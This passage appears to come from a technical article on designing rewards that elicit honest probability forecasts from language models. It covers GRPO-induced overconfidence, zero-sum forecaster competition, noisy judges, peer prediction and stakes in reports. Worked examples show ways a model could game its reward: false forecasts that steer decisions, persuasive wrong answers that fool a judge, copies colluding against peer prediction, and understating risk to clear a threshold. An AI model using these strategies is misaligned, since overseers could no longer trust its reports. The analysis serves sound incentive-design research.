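Chan's solution is to give a fixed reward whatever happens and leave the audit as the only incentive, which makes the honest report exactly optimal. But the chance of failing the audit has to depend on how far the report is from the truth, so the auditor needs a way to know the truth. Chan also says it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm for failing the audit.

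Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. This removes any influence that works through the choice of action, but it gives the forecaster a reason to steer that choice. Suppose a doctor picks whichever treatment has the higher forecast chance of a cure. Treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. An honest forecaster has an expected log loss of 0.69, because the doctor picks A. A forecaster who says A cures only 20% but is honest about B gets the doctor to pick B, and has an expected loss of 0.56.

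Hudson solves this by making two forecasters compete. Each receives their own score minus the other's, and the doctor believes the higher forecast for each treatment. If one forecaster falsely says 20% for treatment A and the other honestly says 50%, the doctor still picks A. The first forecaster then expects to lose 0.22 and the second to gain 0.22. Neither forecaster benefits from steering the doctor towards a more predictable treatment, since that would raise both scores equally. Hudson proves that among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can elicit honest forecasts for the chosen action and always lead to the best choice.

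The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true chances, and it establishes only a weak incentive for honesty about actions that nobody takes. It also assumes that the forecasters act separately. If both say that A cures 20%, each scores zero, the same as if both had been honest. Either forecaster could gain if it alone told the truth, but two copies of a model that coordinated their answers would have no reason to do so.

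Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training could exploit a forecast's effect on the decision. Under an ordinary score, models became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under the zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, and it worked faster than only removing the incentive to manipulate when it compared two different predictions from the same model. The experiments used a toy setting, and the forecasters were versions of the same small network.

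### When the algorithm rescales the reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular reinforcement learning method for language models. The model answers the same question several times. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely.

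Dividing a reward by a constant would not change the best report. But this divisor depends on the outcome, because the same reports can have widely spread rewards if an event happens and similar rewards if it doesn't.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model gives two answers, one reporting 70% and the other 90%. The table shows the 90% answer's reward under the Brier score, relative to the group's average.

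| | If the event happens | If it does not | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before division | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| After division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. The 90% answer scores slightly higher 70% of the time and much lower 30% of the time. Training favors this overconfident answer because the size of the difference no longer counts.

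Larger groups have a similar problem. Suppose the true chance is p and the model's reports cluster tightly around c. Under the Brier score, the spread of rewards is proportional to 1 − c if the event happens and to c if it doesn't. Dividing by these spreads changes the best report to one with odds of

p/(1 − p) × c/(1 − c).

If p and c are both 70%, the new best report is 84.5%. Once the reports cluster there, the best report becomes 92.7%, and further rounds push it towards certainty. The same ratio of spreads holds for the log score and every other smooth, strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event, so switching between these scores does not prevent the drift. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that with more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

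*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrates the effect in two experiments with the log score as the reward. The first used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true chance of a "yes", and a minimal model that chose a probability from 1% to 99%. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, and the reward was based on real laboratory results. The paper compares GRPO with RLOO and PPO, which don't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the others, and PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

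| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Accuracy, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, GRPO drove the reports to 99% whenever the true chance was above 50% and to 1% whenever it was below. Accuracy hardly changed, because it depends only on which side of 50% a report falls, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The problem did show up in the original reward, which in the gene experiment began to fall on held-out questions early in training.

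The fix is to leave out the division, as *AlphaBet* does. Tan and colleagues also left it out when they compared confidence rewards, so the division cannot explain the differences they found.

A single outcome is also a noisy training signal, even when the reward is right on average. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained models to predict the winner of American football games in progress. Rewarding the models on the actual result failed, partly because of this noise and partly because training corrupted their written reasoning. They instead rewarded agreement with how often teams had won from similar positions in the past, and stopped the training signal from altering the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market. However, this kind of reward is highest when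 the model reports the estimated win rate, so the model would also learn any error in that estimate.

### When the model cannot represent the truth

Many losses elicit the mean, and a model that can report the true mean in every case should do so under all of them. If it cannot, it may trade off errors across cases differently under each loss.

Suppose the average repair costs 10 for a small house and 40 for a large one that is twice the size, and the two are equally common. A model whose reports must be proportional to size can report 10 and 20, or 20 and 40, but never 10 and 40. The table shows its best reports under three Bregman losses, where x is the report and y is the actual cost.

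| Loss | Small house (true mean 10) | Large house (true mean 40) |
|---|---|---|
| (x − y)² | 18 | 36 |
| y log(y/x) − y + x | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| y/x − log(y/x) − 1 | 15 | 30 |

Squared error depends on the size of an error in money, so it favours accuracy on large houses. The last loss depends only on the ratio of cost to report, so it gives more weight to the small house, where 18 is nearly double the true mean.

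The two losses also rank models differently. A model that reports 18 and 36 has an average squared error 40 higher than one that reports the true means, while a model that reports 15 and 30 has an error 62.5 higher. Under the ratio loss, the increases are 0.075 and 0.059, so the second model does better.

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) proves that all consistent losses rank two forecasters the same way if one has all the other's information, neither uses the wrong kind of model, and neither has estimated their model's parameters imperfectly. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss. The same is true for forecasts of quantiles and whole distributions. In one simulation, a crude forecast that the next value would equal the last beat a correct model with imperfectly estimated parameters when scored by squared error, but lost to it under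 some other Bregman losses.

Patton found the same problem in forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff ranked first, a survey of professional forecasters second and a survey of consumers third. The ranking changed under Bregman losses that penalised errors in one direction more heavily. Patton concludes that forecasters with imperfect models need to know the exact loss, and that telling them only which feature is wanted, as Gneiting had allowed, is not enough.

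There is no such choice when a feature has essentially only one consistent loss. One example from earlier is the most likely of several answers, which has 0-1 loss. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) describes another, a kind of average for proportions where all consistent losses give the same ranking.

The weights in a joint loss matter for the same reason. In *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, Hu and Kash (2025) studied models that estimate the variance from the mean and the mean square. A Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, has a variance equal to its mean. Suppose the true mean is 4 and the true variance is 9, so the mean square is 25. The best Poisson distribution has a variance of 4 if all the weight is on the mean, and about 4.5 if all the weight is on the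 mean square. In their simulations, the best estimate often came from giving one of the parts no weight, even though a loss without that part would not elicit the variance from an unrestricted model.

A large network is far more flexible than these models, but its estimates are still imperfect and it still lacks some information. A designer should therefore pick the proper score that penalizes errors most heavily where they would do the most harm. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five such scores as rewards for language models, including one that puts the most weight on probabilities around 12.5%. This one could suit someone deciding whether to act on fairly small risks.

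### When a judge can be wrong or nobody sees the outcome

Developers often use another model or a person to judge whether an answer is right. The reward then elicits the chance of a favourable verdict. Suppose the judge makes a mistake 10% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the model believes its answer has a chance p of being right, the chance that the judge accepts it is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

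A model that is 95% sure should therefore state a confidence of 86%, and one that is 5% sure should state 14%. The model would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who checked it with the same judge. Tan and colleagues list this kind of grading noise among the limitations of their experiments.

If the designer knows the judge's error rate, here 10%, they can subtract 0.1 from the stated confidence and divide by 0.8 to recover p, the model's actual confidence. They can instead correct the reward. Let R be the reward for a right answer with a given confidence and W the reward for a wrong one. The designer gives a reward of (0.9R − 0.1W)/0.8 when the judge accepts the answer and (0.9W − 0.1R)/0.8 when the judge rejects it. The average reward is then R for a right answer and W for a wrong one. The corrected rewards vary more, so training needs more examples. Experts can estimate the error rate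 by rechecking a sample of verdicts.

The correction fails if the judge's mistakes depend on the answer. Suppose the model's honest answer has a 60% chance of being right, so this judge accepts it 58% of the time. The model also knows a persuasive answer that is certainly wrong but would be accepted 80% of the time. Under the RLCR reward, the honest answer earns at most 0.34 on average and the wrong one 0.64, so the best policy is to give the wrong answer with 80% confidence.

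Whether an outcome is observed can also depend on the outcome itself. Suppose a repair is equally likely to cost 10 or 60, and the model learns the cost only if the owner goes ahead. Owners always go ahead when the cost is 10 but only 20% of the time when it is 60. The observed costs average about 18, so a model trained on them with squared error reports about 18 instead of the true average of 35. A designer who knows the 20% figure can fix this by counting each observed cost of 60 five times. If owners never went ahead with expensive repairs, no weighting could recover the true average.

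When nobody observes the truth, *peer prediction* methods reward a respondent according to what other respondents say. Suppose half of all answers are right and two reviewers each judge them correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. If the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 otherwise, and the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer earns 0.82 on average by reporting their judgment and 0.18 by reporting the opposite. But if both always say "right", they earn 1 every time without reading the answers.

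Rewarding simple agreement also fails when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 95% of answers are right, a reviewer who thinks an answer is wrong should still expect the other reviewer to accept it 64% of the time, so lying brings a higher expected reward. More careful methods correct for how common each verdict is. Prelec's truth serum, for example, favours answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Such methods generally need respondents whose information is related, who share some assumptions about how it is related, and who do not coordinate. Copies of one language model are poorly suited to these methods because they tend to make the same mistakes.

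### When the reporter has a stake in the report

During training, a model has a stake in its report whenever another part of the reward depends on the reported number. For example, human raters might prefer answers that sound more confident. Suppose the model believes an event has a chance p and reports q. The designer multiplies the Brier score by k, and the outside payoff is b times q. Apart from a constant, the expected reward is

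−k(q − p)² + bq,

which is highest at

q = p + b/(2k).

If b is 0.2 and k is 1, a model that believes 70% should report 80%. To keep the error to one percentage point, k has to be 50 times b, which is 10 in this example. Halving the error requires doubling k. If the designer knows the outside payoff exactly, they can subtract it from the reward and remove the error.

A payoff that depends on a threshold is harder to outweigh. Suppose a project goes ahead only if the reported risk is at most 5%, and the model then receives a bonus B. If the model believes the risk is 8%, reporting 5% lowers its expected score by k × 0.03² under a Brier score scaled by k. Honest reporting earns more only if k is more than about 1,100 times B. Whatever the size of k, a model whose belief is only slightly above the threshold still gains by reporting 5%. To confine such lies to beliefs within one percentage point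 of the threshold, k must be at least 10,000 times B.

The choice of score matters most for rare events. Suppose a model believes that a risk is 1 in 1,000 and loses 0.2 times the risk it reports. With k = 1, its best report is zero under the Brier score and about 1 in 1,200 under the log score.

If the model also chooses the answer, the designer has to increase the reward for correctness along with k, so that the model can't get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrong.

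A stake in the outcome alone is less of a problem. A model might gain 5 points whenever the event happens, whatever it reported. If the report cannot influence the event, this adds the same amount to the expected reward of every report, so the honest report stays best for a model that maximises its average reward. When it can, the model has a reason to report whichever forecast makes the event more likely.
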